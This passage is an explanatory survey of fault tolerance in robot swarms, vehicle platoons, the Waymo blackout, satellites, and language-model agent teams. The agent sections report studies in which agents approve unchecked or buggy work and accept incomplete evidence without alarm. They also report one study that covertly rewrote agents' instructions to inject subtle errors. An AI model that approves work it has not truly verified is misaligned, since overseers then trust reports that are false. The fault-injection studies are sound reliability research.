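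Keeping the network robust can conflict with avoiding obstacles, because a robot may have to move away from its neighbours to get around an obstacle. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Resilience Using Control Barrier Functions* keeps the network resilient with a control barrier function, which limits a robot's movements so that some quantity doesn't fall below a set minimum. The controller can combine this limit with similar ones that prevent collisions. The researchers tested the method on real robots that flocked through cluttered spaces with adversarial robots among them. These tests were case studies, so they are better evidence that the method can work on real robots than that it is reliable.

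### Finding the faulty robot instead

Filtering never identifies the faulty robot, so the healthy ones must keep discarding values for as long as they work together. The alternative is to find and remove the faulty robot. In *Distributed Real-time Fault Detection and Isolation For Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2012), Guo, Dimarogonas and Johansson have each robot compare its neighbours' actual movements with the movements their control rule requires. It judges a neighbour faulty if the difference exceeds a threshold, which can be a fixed allowance for disturbances plus a share of the expected movement. With an allowance of 1 cm plus 20 percent, a robot that should move 10 cm may be off by 3 cm, so it would be judged faulty if it moved only 5 cm.

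The monitoring robot can learn the expected movement in three ways:

- The neighbour announces its position and its planned movement. This reveals a broken motor, but not a wrong calculation, because the neighbour then announces the wrong movement and carries it out.
- The neighbour announces its position and those of its own neighbours, and the monitoring robot does the calculation itself. This also reveals wrong calculations, provided that all the robots use the same control rule and the announced positions are true.
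- The monitoring robot measures all these positions with its own sensors. Its sensors must then reach more than twice as far as the distance at which robots respond to one another. If they respond to others within 2 metres, each must see further than 4 metres.

Removing the faulty robot also requires coordination. A healthy robot that starts ignoring a neighbour no longer moves as the others expect, so they may classify it as faulty too, and the error can spread through the group. Guo and colleagues avoid this by having all the robots correct their positions at the same moment, once per cycle. Each robot adds up how far the faulty neighbour has pulled it since the detection. If the total is 3 cm to the east, the robot moves 3 cm to the west when the cycle ends. Fault detection then pauses for one step so that these corrections don't cause alarms.

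In simulations with eight robots, one broke down and another moved away from the group. The remaining robots still agreed on a common position in one test and reached the planned spacing in another.

This method removes a faulty robot's influence instead of just limiting it, and Lee and Panagou list isolation as one way to reduce the robustness a network needs. But like Millard's simulations of neighbouring robots, it depends on an accurate model. It also misses some false information, because a robot that starts with a wrong measurement and then averages correctly moves exactly as expected. W-MSR can limit the effect of that measurement because it uses only the values and needs no model. Not needing a model also makes the idea easier to transfer, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language-model agents.

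### Correcting a weak motor

Some faulty robots can stay in the formation. In *Distributed Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Consensus Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Actuator Faults*, Khalili, Zhang and colleagues (2015) studied vehicles whose actuators, the parts that produce movement, lose some of their effect. Each vehicle predicts its position from its commands and compares the prediction with its measured position. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the vehicle switches to a second controller, which estimates the fraction of the actuator's effect that remains and divides each command by it. For example, if the wheels deliver only 60 percent of the commanded speed, the controller commands about 1.67 times the intended speed. It keeps adjusting the estimate according to how far the vehicle is from its neighbours' positions.

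In the simulation, five vehicles followed a moving leader. One lost 40 percent of its actuator effectiveness after 5 seconds, and another lost 35 percent after 8 seconds. Both detected the fault almost immediately. The whole group's tracking errors shrank to zero with the second controller but persisted without it. But the simulated actuators had no maximum output. A real vehicle already running at 80 percent of its top speed could not make up for a 40 percent loss, so the formation would have to slow down or leave that vehicle behind.

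*Distributed Fault-Tolerant Control for Networked Robots in the Presence of Recoverable/Unrecoverable Faults* (Arrichiello, Marino and Pierri, 2017) presents a method in which a robot compensates for its own fault if it can. If it can't, its teammates remove it and rearrange the mission. Every robot estimates the whole team's state from its neighbours' messages, so it can detect a fault even in a teammate it has no direct link to. The method also allows for a robot that leaves its planned path to avoid an obstacle, which could otherwise look like a fault. Arrichiello and colleagues tested the method only in simulations.

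### When the outlier is right

In the pressure example, the 100 could be the only correct reading, perhaps because glare on the gauge misled the other four robots while the fifth had a clear view. If all five exchange values, the four discard the fifth robot's value at every step. The fifth robot keeps its own value in the average but drops the 9, so its estimate falls from 100 to 33.25 after one step. The group eventually agrees on 11, and even the robot that was right no longer has the correct value. Plain averaging would have produced 28.4, which is also wrong but closer to 100.

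Likewise, if only the front robot can see a cliff and turns away, W-MSR treats its new heading like that of a robot with a jammed compass. If several leaders send the same value, it can get through the filter. According to *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024), healthy followers are certain to adopt the leaders' value if the network meets a stricter version of the (2*F* + 1)-robust condition. Another option is to designate some agents as trusted, which also reduces the number of links needed but leaves the group exposed if a trusted agent fails.

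With *F* = 1, two robots with a clear view of the gauge would be enough to raise the group's estimate, because each of the others can drop only one high reading, but two robots with the same broken sensor would raise it just as much.

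## Vehicles that lose contact or stop together (from 2014)

A few seconds of drift may do little harm in a formation of laboratory robots, but it is dangerous among vehicles following one another at motorway speed. In a platoon, each vehicle can follow the one ahead more closely than a human driver safely could, because it receives that vehicle's intended acceleration by radio. Engineers call this cooperative adaptive cruise control. Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses only the vehicle's own sensors, typically a radar that measures the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead.

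Designers usually set the distance between vehicles as a time gap, which is the time a vehicle needs to reach the point where the one ahead is now. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a gap of 0.5 seconds is 12.5 metres.

### How a small disturbance grows along the line

Suppose a follower without radio accelerates by 0.2 m/s² for every metre it is too far back and by 0.7 m/s² for every m/s by which the vehicle ahead is faster. It reacts only after the distance or speed has changed, so it has to catch up and may overshoot. The next vehicle then has a larger change to follow. If the leader's speed swings by 1 m/s either side of its average every 22 seconds, the swings along the line are as follows:

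| Time gap | Information used | Change in swing per vehicle | Swing of the tenth follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Own sensors | 10% larger | 2.6 m/s |
| 0.5 s | Own sensors and radio | 10% smaller | 0.4 m/s |
| 1.5 s | Own sensors | 9% smaller | 0.4 m/s |

The swing of each follower, divided by that of the vehicle ahead, is

√[ (*p*² + *q*²*ω*²) / ((*p* − *ω*²)² + (*q* + *ph*)²*ω*²) ]

where *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.7, *h* is the time gap and *ω* is 2π divided by the period of the swing. A platoon is "string stable" if this ratio never exceeds 1. Without radio, that requires a gap of at least 1.2 seconds. If the follower also adds the acceleration it receives by radio, the first *p*² becomes (*p* − *ω*²)², and the ratio stays below 1 for any gap. These figures assume that vehicles and radio respond instantly. Real engines and brakes take time to respond, so real platoons need longer gaps.

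### Replacing the lost radio data

According to *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments*, radio data may determine about 80 percent of a follower's control action. When contact is lost, the simplest fallback is ordinary adaptive cruise control, but this makes the platoon unstable at short gaps.

Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues proposed a milder fallback in *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2014):

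1. While messages arrive in time, the follower uses the acceleration it receives by radio.
2. If messages keep failing to arrive, or arrive too late to be useful, the follower estimates the acceleration of the vehicle ahead from its own sensors.
3. It uses this estimate in place of the radio data, with a longer time gap because the estimate is less accurate and lags behind the true value.

In simulations and experiments, this method damped disturbances noticeably better than ordinary adaptive cruise control. It protects against lost messages only while the vehicle's radar works.

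At 25 m/s, lengthening the gap from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds takes up another 25 metres of road per following vehicle, or 250 metres for ten followers. With cars 5 metres long, the capacity of a lane falls from about 5,100 cars an hour to about 2,100.

Opening the gaps also takes time. If each follower drives 1 m/s slower than the vehicle ahead, all the gaps open in about 25 seconds, but the tenth follower is then driving 10 m/s slower than the leader, which could be dangerous for traffic behind it. If no vehicle may slow by more than 2 m/s, the last one needs about two minutes. Until the gaps are open, the platoon's stability depends on the estimate.

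A platoon can use more than two gaps between vehicles. Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability*, adjust the gap according to how many messages in a row the network loses. *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons* describes a more general approach, in which designers rank the operating modes from most to least acceptable and the vehicle uses the best one still available.

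### A stop that is safe for one vehicle

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it has no driver to take over, so it tries to reach a "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses this term for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping this way is fail-safe behaviour, because the car gives up progress to stay safe.

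A car may also stop for a shorter time to request remote assistance. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally do this when they are unsure how to proceed. Such a pause isn't necessarily a minimal risk condition, since the car is expected to drive on, but it also depends on standing still being safe.

That is often true for one car, because other traffic can go around it. If fifty cars stop at fifty junctions, an ambulance may have no clear route. The cars may also all need help from the same people.

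Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has ten remote operators, each of whom can answer one request a minute. If each car normally needs help once every 200 minutes, the fleet makes four requests a minute and the operators can keep up. During a blackout, each moving car needs help once every 40 minutes, so the fleet makes 20 requests a minute and a queue forms. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when about 400 cars are waiting. Half the fleet is standing still, although no car is broken, and each car waits about 40 minutes for an answer.

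### The San Francisco power outage

Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis (robotaxis), had about 1,000 vehicles in the city. Many stopped in traffic.

In its formal response to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

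| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark. Waymo's vehicles have no notable problems for several hours. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some vehicles because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Requests for remote assistance rise well above normal, and answers take longer. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall. |

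Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. Its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

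The vehicles all encountered dark traffic signals, followed the same rule for handling them and relied on the same group of people to answer their requests. This was a common-cause failure, which could happen without a defect in any vehicle. Koopman called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Axios reported that the outage also disrupted cellular networks, but Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests.

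Some reports overstated how many vehicles stopped. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo vehicles entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The figure must refer to stops, since a vehicle can stop several times. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle needed outside help to proceed. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself.

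Even so, the remaining cases seriously disrupted emergency services. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals and at least three vehicles that directly hindered responders. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The backlog had therefore also slowed the hotline that responders needed to get the vehicles moved.

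### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces requests. At the hearing in March 2026, it apologized and said it had trained its hotline staff further and introduced a way to prioritize urgent problems.

Reducing confirmation checks makes vehicles less dependent on remote operators, but it also gives people fewer chances to catch a vehicle's mistake before the vehicle enters a junction. Waymo has not compared these risks in its published accounts of the outage.

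The city's emergency and fire departments also wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices automatically. KQED reports that Waymo's representative could not commit to this at the hearing. A state law required operators to provide a phone line by 1 July 2026 so that first responders could reach a person within 30 seconds.

Three days after that deadline, dozens of Waymo vehicles were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that, according to reports, the manual overrides meant for public safety staff had not worked as designed. His letter, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), also asks for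 proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events.

In August 2026, staff at the Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion, after asking the company in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the December outage. The staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the vehicles can operate safely on public roads. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported in July on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

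Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that several robotaxis had caused traffic jams on flooded streets. The blackout update addresses dark traffic signals, but crowds and floods can also disrupt many vehicles at once.

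### Satellites that cannot stop

A satellite cannot stop when it loses contact. NASA's Starling mission, launched in July 2023, tested how four small satellites could coordinate in orbit. *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the satellites divided up the observation of GPS signals to study the upper atmosphere. Each satellite planned for the whole group, using its own measurements and the messages it received. They reached consensus when all their plans matched.

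In one sample of 2,709 one-second steps, the three participating satellites agreed in only 893, or about a third. But when they disagreed, they took an average of 2.04 seconds to agree again and never more than 46 seconds, which is within the goal of five minutes. This non-masking recovery is good enough here because a brief disagreement at worst makes the observations less useful.

The fourth satellite, Starling-1, never joined the experiment. A hardware fault limited its radio link from the ground, so it could not receive the software update it needed to take part. The other satellites could not pass on the update either, because the links between satellites were unreliable for files larger than about 50 kilobytes. A network that is good enough for coordination may therefore be too limited to update a member's software.

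Starling's software was supposed to plan the satellites' manoeuvres, but people on the ground had to check each plan for possible collisions and approve it. The first plan called for a total speed change of 4.56 m/s, when the limit was 0.6 m/s. Later plans met the limits, but tests showed that the software sent its commands at the wrong times. The satellites never carried out these plans, and ground controllers commanded the manoeuvres that kept the group together.

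In a 2025 extension of the mission, a satellite switched on its radio to alert the others only when it detected a sharp change in the atmosphere (NASA, 2025). This saves power, but silence is no longer a sign of failure, because a healthy satellite with nothing to report is also silent.

Messages that describe only changes can also cause problems when one is lost. In an early design for VISORS, a mission with two spacecraft, the active spacecraft sent each change of operating mode only once. If the passive one missed the change from mode 1 to mode 2, it could not correctly process the next change, from 2 to 3. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes how developers found this defect before flight when they randomly dropped and delayed simulated messages and the program crashed. Regularly sending the current mode as well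 would let a later message correct the effect of a lost one.

### Local fallback, central command or human help

Local fallback works best when the right response depends on things a vehicle can measure for itself. A platoon member mainly needs to track the vehicle ahead, which it can do with radar. The method also scales well because each added vehicle brings its own sensors and computer. But a robotaxi that stops for a good reason may not detect that it is blocking another one. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some robotaxis in the outage were blocking one another. Clearing them could require moving certain vehicles first, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle independently.

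A central operator can see such patterns, mark a region as dangerous and recall vehicles in a sensible order. It needs working communication, and a mistaken command can affect the whole fleet. It also has to act early. Waymo suspended its service nearly six hours after the first traffic signals went dark and almost an hour after requests surged. By then, the recalled vehicles had to drive through congested streets.

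Human assistance is most useful in situations the designers did not foresee, but its capacity is limited. KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43 vehicles even if every operator was on duty. San Francisco's deputy fire chief said that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle even when firefighters reach the company. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), engineering professor Missy Cummings said the outage showed a need to regulate remote operation. Even a large remote staff could not help if an earthquake cut off the mobile network.

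The three can support one another if the fleet limits in advance how many cars can be in an affected area. In the earlier example, ten operators can answer ten requests a minute and each moving car in the blackout makes one request every 40 minutes, so the operators can support at most 400 cars there, and fewer if the company wants short waits. A central rule could keep other cars out of the area, but those inside would still need a way to clear the road on their own if they lost contact. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for Waymo, because at the hearing the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or how long its disabled vehicles had blocked traffic.

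## How faults spread among language-model agents (from 2023)

Developers began building teams of language-model agents in 2023, for example to write software or look up information. When one agent sends another an incomplete report, the second may carry on with what it received, so the fault can be harder to notice than a stalled robotaxi.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model working in a loop. The model plans the next step. A program around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into an action, such as running code, and returns the result to the model as new input. In a team, each agent also has a role, such as planner, programmer or tester, and one agent's output can become another's input.

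The agents mostly communicate in ordinary language. Suppose one writes, "The pipes in rooms 12 and 13 are dry. The pipe in room 14 is leaking", and only the first sentence arrives. The shortened report is still grammatical and true. A conventional program that expected an entry for every room would reject it, but a language model can easily accept it and conclude that nothing is leaking.

### What goes wrong in ordinary runs

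For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected records of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks (ready-made systems for running agent teams). The tasks included programming, mathematics and general assistance. Depending on the framework, 41 to 86.7 percent of attempts failed.

Six experts read about 150 records, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and drew up a list of 14 failure types called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. In a check, 94 percent of its labels matched those of experts.

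| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring task requirements (11.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%), departing from the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
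| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one run, an agent that handled a phone's functions didn't tell its supervisor what format usernames had to have. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Tambe's helicopter pilots had a rule for deciding when to report a fact that teammates might not know, but these agents had to rely on their general ability to judge what others needed.

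A team of agents built with the ChatDev framework wrote a chess program and approved it because it compiled, although it didn't follow the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall goal raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 percent, and clearer roles raised it by 9.4 percent. The model stayed the same, so part of the problem was how the developers had organized the team.

The study used versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. These models are now old, so the percentages may not describe current teams. But poor checking persisted in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents running on Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure type. With Gemini-3-Flash, for example, it occurred in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent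 of successful ones.

The list of failure types also depends on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that keep private information and work for different people or organizations. Such a team can fail because nobody discovers that a member has an ability the team needs, a type of failure MAST doesn't cover. Repeated steps, the most common type in MAST, have no counterpart in the 2026 study because they presuppose a shared process.

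A MAST label describes what went wrong but not where the first error occurred. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to their first error. The median first error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence in the record, such as a search result or a message from another agent, contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence.

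A language model did this tracing too, and it rated its own confidence as high in fewer than half the cases. A simple text search, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement, found that in 26 of 58 runs of one agent team, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. From the answer alone, these failures would have looked like faults in the agents' reasoning.

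### Damaging messages on purpose

Records of ordinary runs can't show how much harm a particular fault does, because several things often go wrong at once. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, therefore damaged messages between healthy agents and compared the results with undamaged runs of the same tasks. The study covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. The teams used DeepSeek V4 Flash or one of two Qwen models, in three topologies:

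- **Sequential:** A planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- **Flat:** The chain is the same, but the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.
- **Hierarchical:** A supervisor instructs the worker, receives its evidence, checks it and decides.

The researchers intervened when an agent requested an action, when the result came back, and when the worker handed over its evidence. In one condition of the main test, the request never arrived. In five others, the evidence was incomplete, altered, out of date, too late or missing entirely.

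Of the 15,882 faults that took effect in this test, 80.2 percent ended in task failure. Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7 percent were silent, with no immediate sign of trouble. The share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence incomplete | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Evidence out of date | 10.0% |
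| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

A time limit can reveal a missing message because the agent is left waiting, but an agent that receives an incomplete message can continue working with it. In one run, the verifier accepted evidence that arrived without three required fields, and no agent raised an alarm.

The researchers counted that run as a failure, even though its final answer was correct, because the task also required the delivered evidence to support the answer. That standard is reasonable when someone has to be able to check the work, but it means the failure rates include some runs with correct answers.

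The most harmful fault also varied with the task, which a single score for a team's fault tolerance would not show. In the flat topology, altered evidence caused 99.6 percent of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1 percent of software-repair runs. Incomplete evidence caused 53.0 percent of shopping runs and all software-repair runs to fail.

### A second path for the evidence

Under faults, the flat teams completed 53.0 percent of their tasks, the sequential teams 3.3 percent and the hierarchical teams 3.2 percent. The flat teams did better mostly because the worker had a direct link to the deciding agent, which still had a copy of the evidence when the verifier failed to receive it.

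The website administration tasks show how much depends on where the fault occurs. The table gives the success rates of teams using DeepSeek when one message was lost:

| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an action | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Result of an action | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Worker's evidence | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

Teams often recovered from the loss of a result because they were still using the website and could look at it again. Of the 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with this fault, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that received no later table failed. Teams could not replace evidence lost when the worker handed it over, because the worker had already finished using the website.

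Five of the six fault conditions in the main test affected the one handoff that the flat topology can bypass. If losses were equally common at all three points, the rates in the table would average about 86 percent for the flat team and 54 percent for the sequential one. The flat team would still have a clear advantage, but a much smaller one than 53 percent against 3 percent. The gap also varies with the task. On three other groups of tasks, no team recovered from a lost request or result, so only the evidence handoff could produce a gap between teams.

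In runs with complete records, the second path reduced the overall failure rate from 94.6 percent in the sequential topology to 32.1 percent, but the share of runs that failed silently fell only from 17.6 to 16.6 percent. About half of the remaining failures were therefore silent, so an operator who judged the flat team by its error messages would overestimate its reliability.

Changing the model helped much less than changing the topology. In a matched set of runs, switching to another of the three models fixed between 0.2 and 4.5 percent of failures, while switching to the flat topology fixed between 19.3 and 27.0 percent. Using a better model doesn't help when the evidence never reaches it. The three models came from different providers and ran on different systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size or ability.

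### Resending messages and checking evidence

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 further runs. The first resends a request that has had no effect and suppresses duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence contains what the task requires and, if it doesn't, retrieves the information again.

Resending messages and suppressing duplicates raised the success rate from 0 to 100 percent when messages were lost or duplicated, but did little when evidence was damaged. Checking the evidence raised the rate from 55.6 to 100 percent when content was missing, and from 50 to 100 percent when the evidence referred to the wrong item. Of 106 failures without protection, resending and suppressing duplicates rescued 67.9 percent and checking evidence rescued the other 32.1 percent, with no overlap. A team exposed to both kinds of fault therefore needs both methods.

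On a separate set of forum tasks, checking the evidence raised success to only 77.8 percent, but teams did no better when there were no faults. The checks had removed the harm done by the faults, and the remaining failures were the teams' ordinary mistakes.

Checking also revealed errors that a correct final answer had hidden. In one test, unprotected flat teams completed every task even though an agent had accepted faulty evidence in 97.2 percent of the runs, because the second path masked the fault.

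Recovery worked only if the team could still get sound evidence from somewhere. The researchers showed this by letting the corruption reach more and more of the team's messages. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18, without and then with both protections:

| Messages affected | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff | 0, then 18 | 18, then 18 |
| First handoff and all replacements | 0, then 0 | 18, then 18 |
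| Every path for the evidence | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

Forwarding corrupted evidence again repeats the mistake, so the agent has to go back to the source, which takes time and computing. Going back only after a failed check, instead of every time, saved two web requests per healthy run, or about 13 to 15 percent of the total.

These protections relied on a precise description of what the evidence had to contain. Developers can write such a description for "find the titles of these two books", but doing so is harder for an open-ended request such as "look for anything unusual in these accounts", because nobody knows in advance which facts a complete report should include.

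### When a hierarchy does better

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They found that one faulty agent reduced average performance by 5.5 percent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 percent in flat teams and 23.7 percent in linear ones. They tested two existing systems of each kind, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

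The researchers created the faults in two ways. In one, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions so that the agent did its usual job but added errors that were hard to notice. In the other, a program changed a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of the agent's messages.

The two studies made different things faulty and used the same names for different designs:

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
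|---|---|---|
| What was faulty | A worker agent | A message between healthy agents |
| Hierarchical team | A top agent compares answers from several agents | A supervisor depends on one worker |
| Flat team | Agents talk to one another in both directions | A chain with a second path for the evidence |
| Most resilient | Hierarchical | Flat |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's success to the top agent, which sees several answers to the same question. If one debater is wrong, a judge can still prefer the other, but the supervisor in the 2026 study has no second answer to choose. The flat team's second path protects against a lost message but not against a worker's mistake, which both paths would carry. In each study, the best design had an alternative to the part that failed.

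The main tests never made the hierarchy's top agent faulty, so they don't show whether its advantage would hold in that case. In a flat and a linear team, programming scores fell further when the researchers rewrote the agents that gave instructions than when they rewrote the agents that carried them out. In the linear team, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. A faulty judge might do similar damage.

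Each of the three averages covers only two systems, so differences in the systems' instructions or number of agents could account for part of the ranking. Also, one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming, the task that suffered most from faulty agents.

Some of the faults spread because the agents relied more on ordinary language than on code. In one example, all six systems accepted a program containing a bug next to a comment saying it had been fixed, though they could find the bug when the comment was absent. In other cases, an added error helped because it was so obvious that another agent requested a correction, and the rewritten code also fixed an older, undetected bug.

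Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the weaker designs. They told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In the programming team with a linear structure, a faulty programmer had reduced the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two remedies together raised it to 75.0. The inspector is also a language model, so if it became faulty, its mistakes could reach the whole team.

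### Do teams multiply errors?

Working in teams may make agents' errors far worse. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and design, using models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families. They reported that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times.

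These numbers do not mean that teams failed 17 or 4 times as often. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the amount of text in the records of the runs. A single agent already failed on 53.4 percent of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. The last column of the table is calculated from the average success rates:

| Design | Tasks completed | Reported error amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
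|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and direct contact | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. A simple bound also limits this ratio. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers *n* agents that each do a separate part of a task and make errors independently with probability *p*. If a single error spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is never more than *n* times *p*. A team of three can therefore fail at most three times as often as one agent.

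The amplification figure also didn't predict success well. In the statistical model, its direct effect was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers gave each design one value and used it for all six sets of tasks, so the figure couldn't reflect how errors spread in a particular task.

The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, where agents could study different documents in parallel, a central coordinator raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, a coordinator reduced success from 56.8 to 28.2 percent. Independent agents did worst overall, but in this study a program joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. The result is therefore weak evidence about independent agents that vote.

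Errors can shrink as answers pass along a chain of agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of up to three agents that answered a question in turn, each seeing the question and all earlier answers. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed some correct material along with the errors.

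These agents could revise every answer, but a chain of agents gives less protection against faults when its members just build on what they receive. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a 2026 case in which later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. *Position* (2026) argues that stronger models may make this worse, because their explanations are more persuasive and their teammates correct them less.

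Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, predict the spread from the behaviour of each agent instead of relying on one figure per design:

1. They run the same task with and without an added error.
2. They measure how much each agent's input and output change, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. From many such pairs, they estimate how strongly each agent passes on different kinds of error.
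4. They combine these estimates along the paths that messages take through the team.

In a simplified case, one agent passes on 80 percent of an error and the next passes on 50 percent of what it receives, so the final answer contains 40 percent of the original error. If a second path carries another 20 percent to the same answer, the total is 60 percent. Across three Qwen models and six team designs, the predicted ranking of set-ups by vulnerability had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the individual agents.

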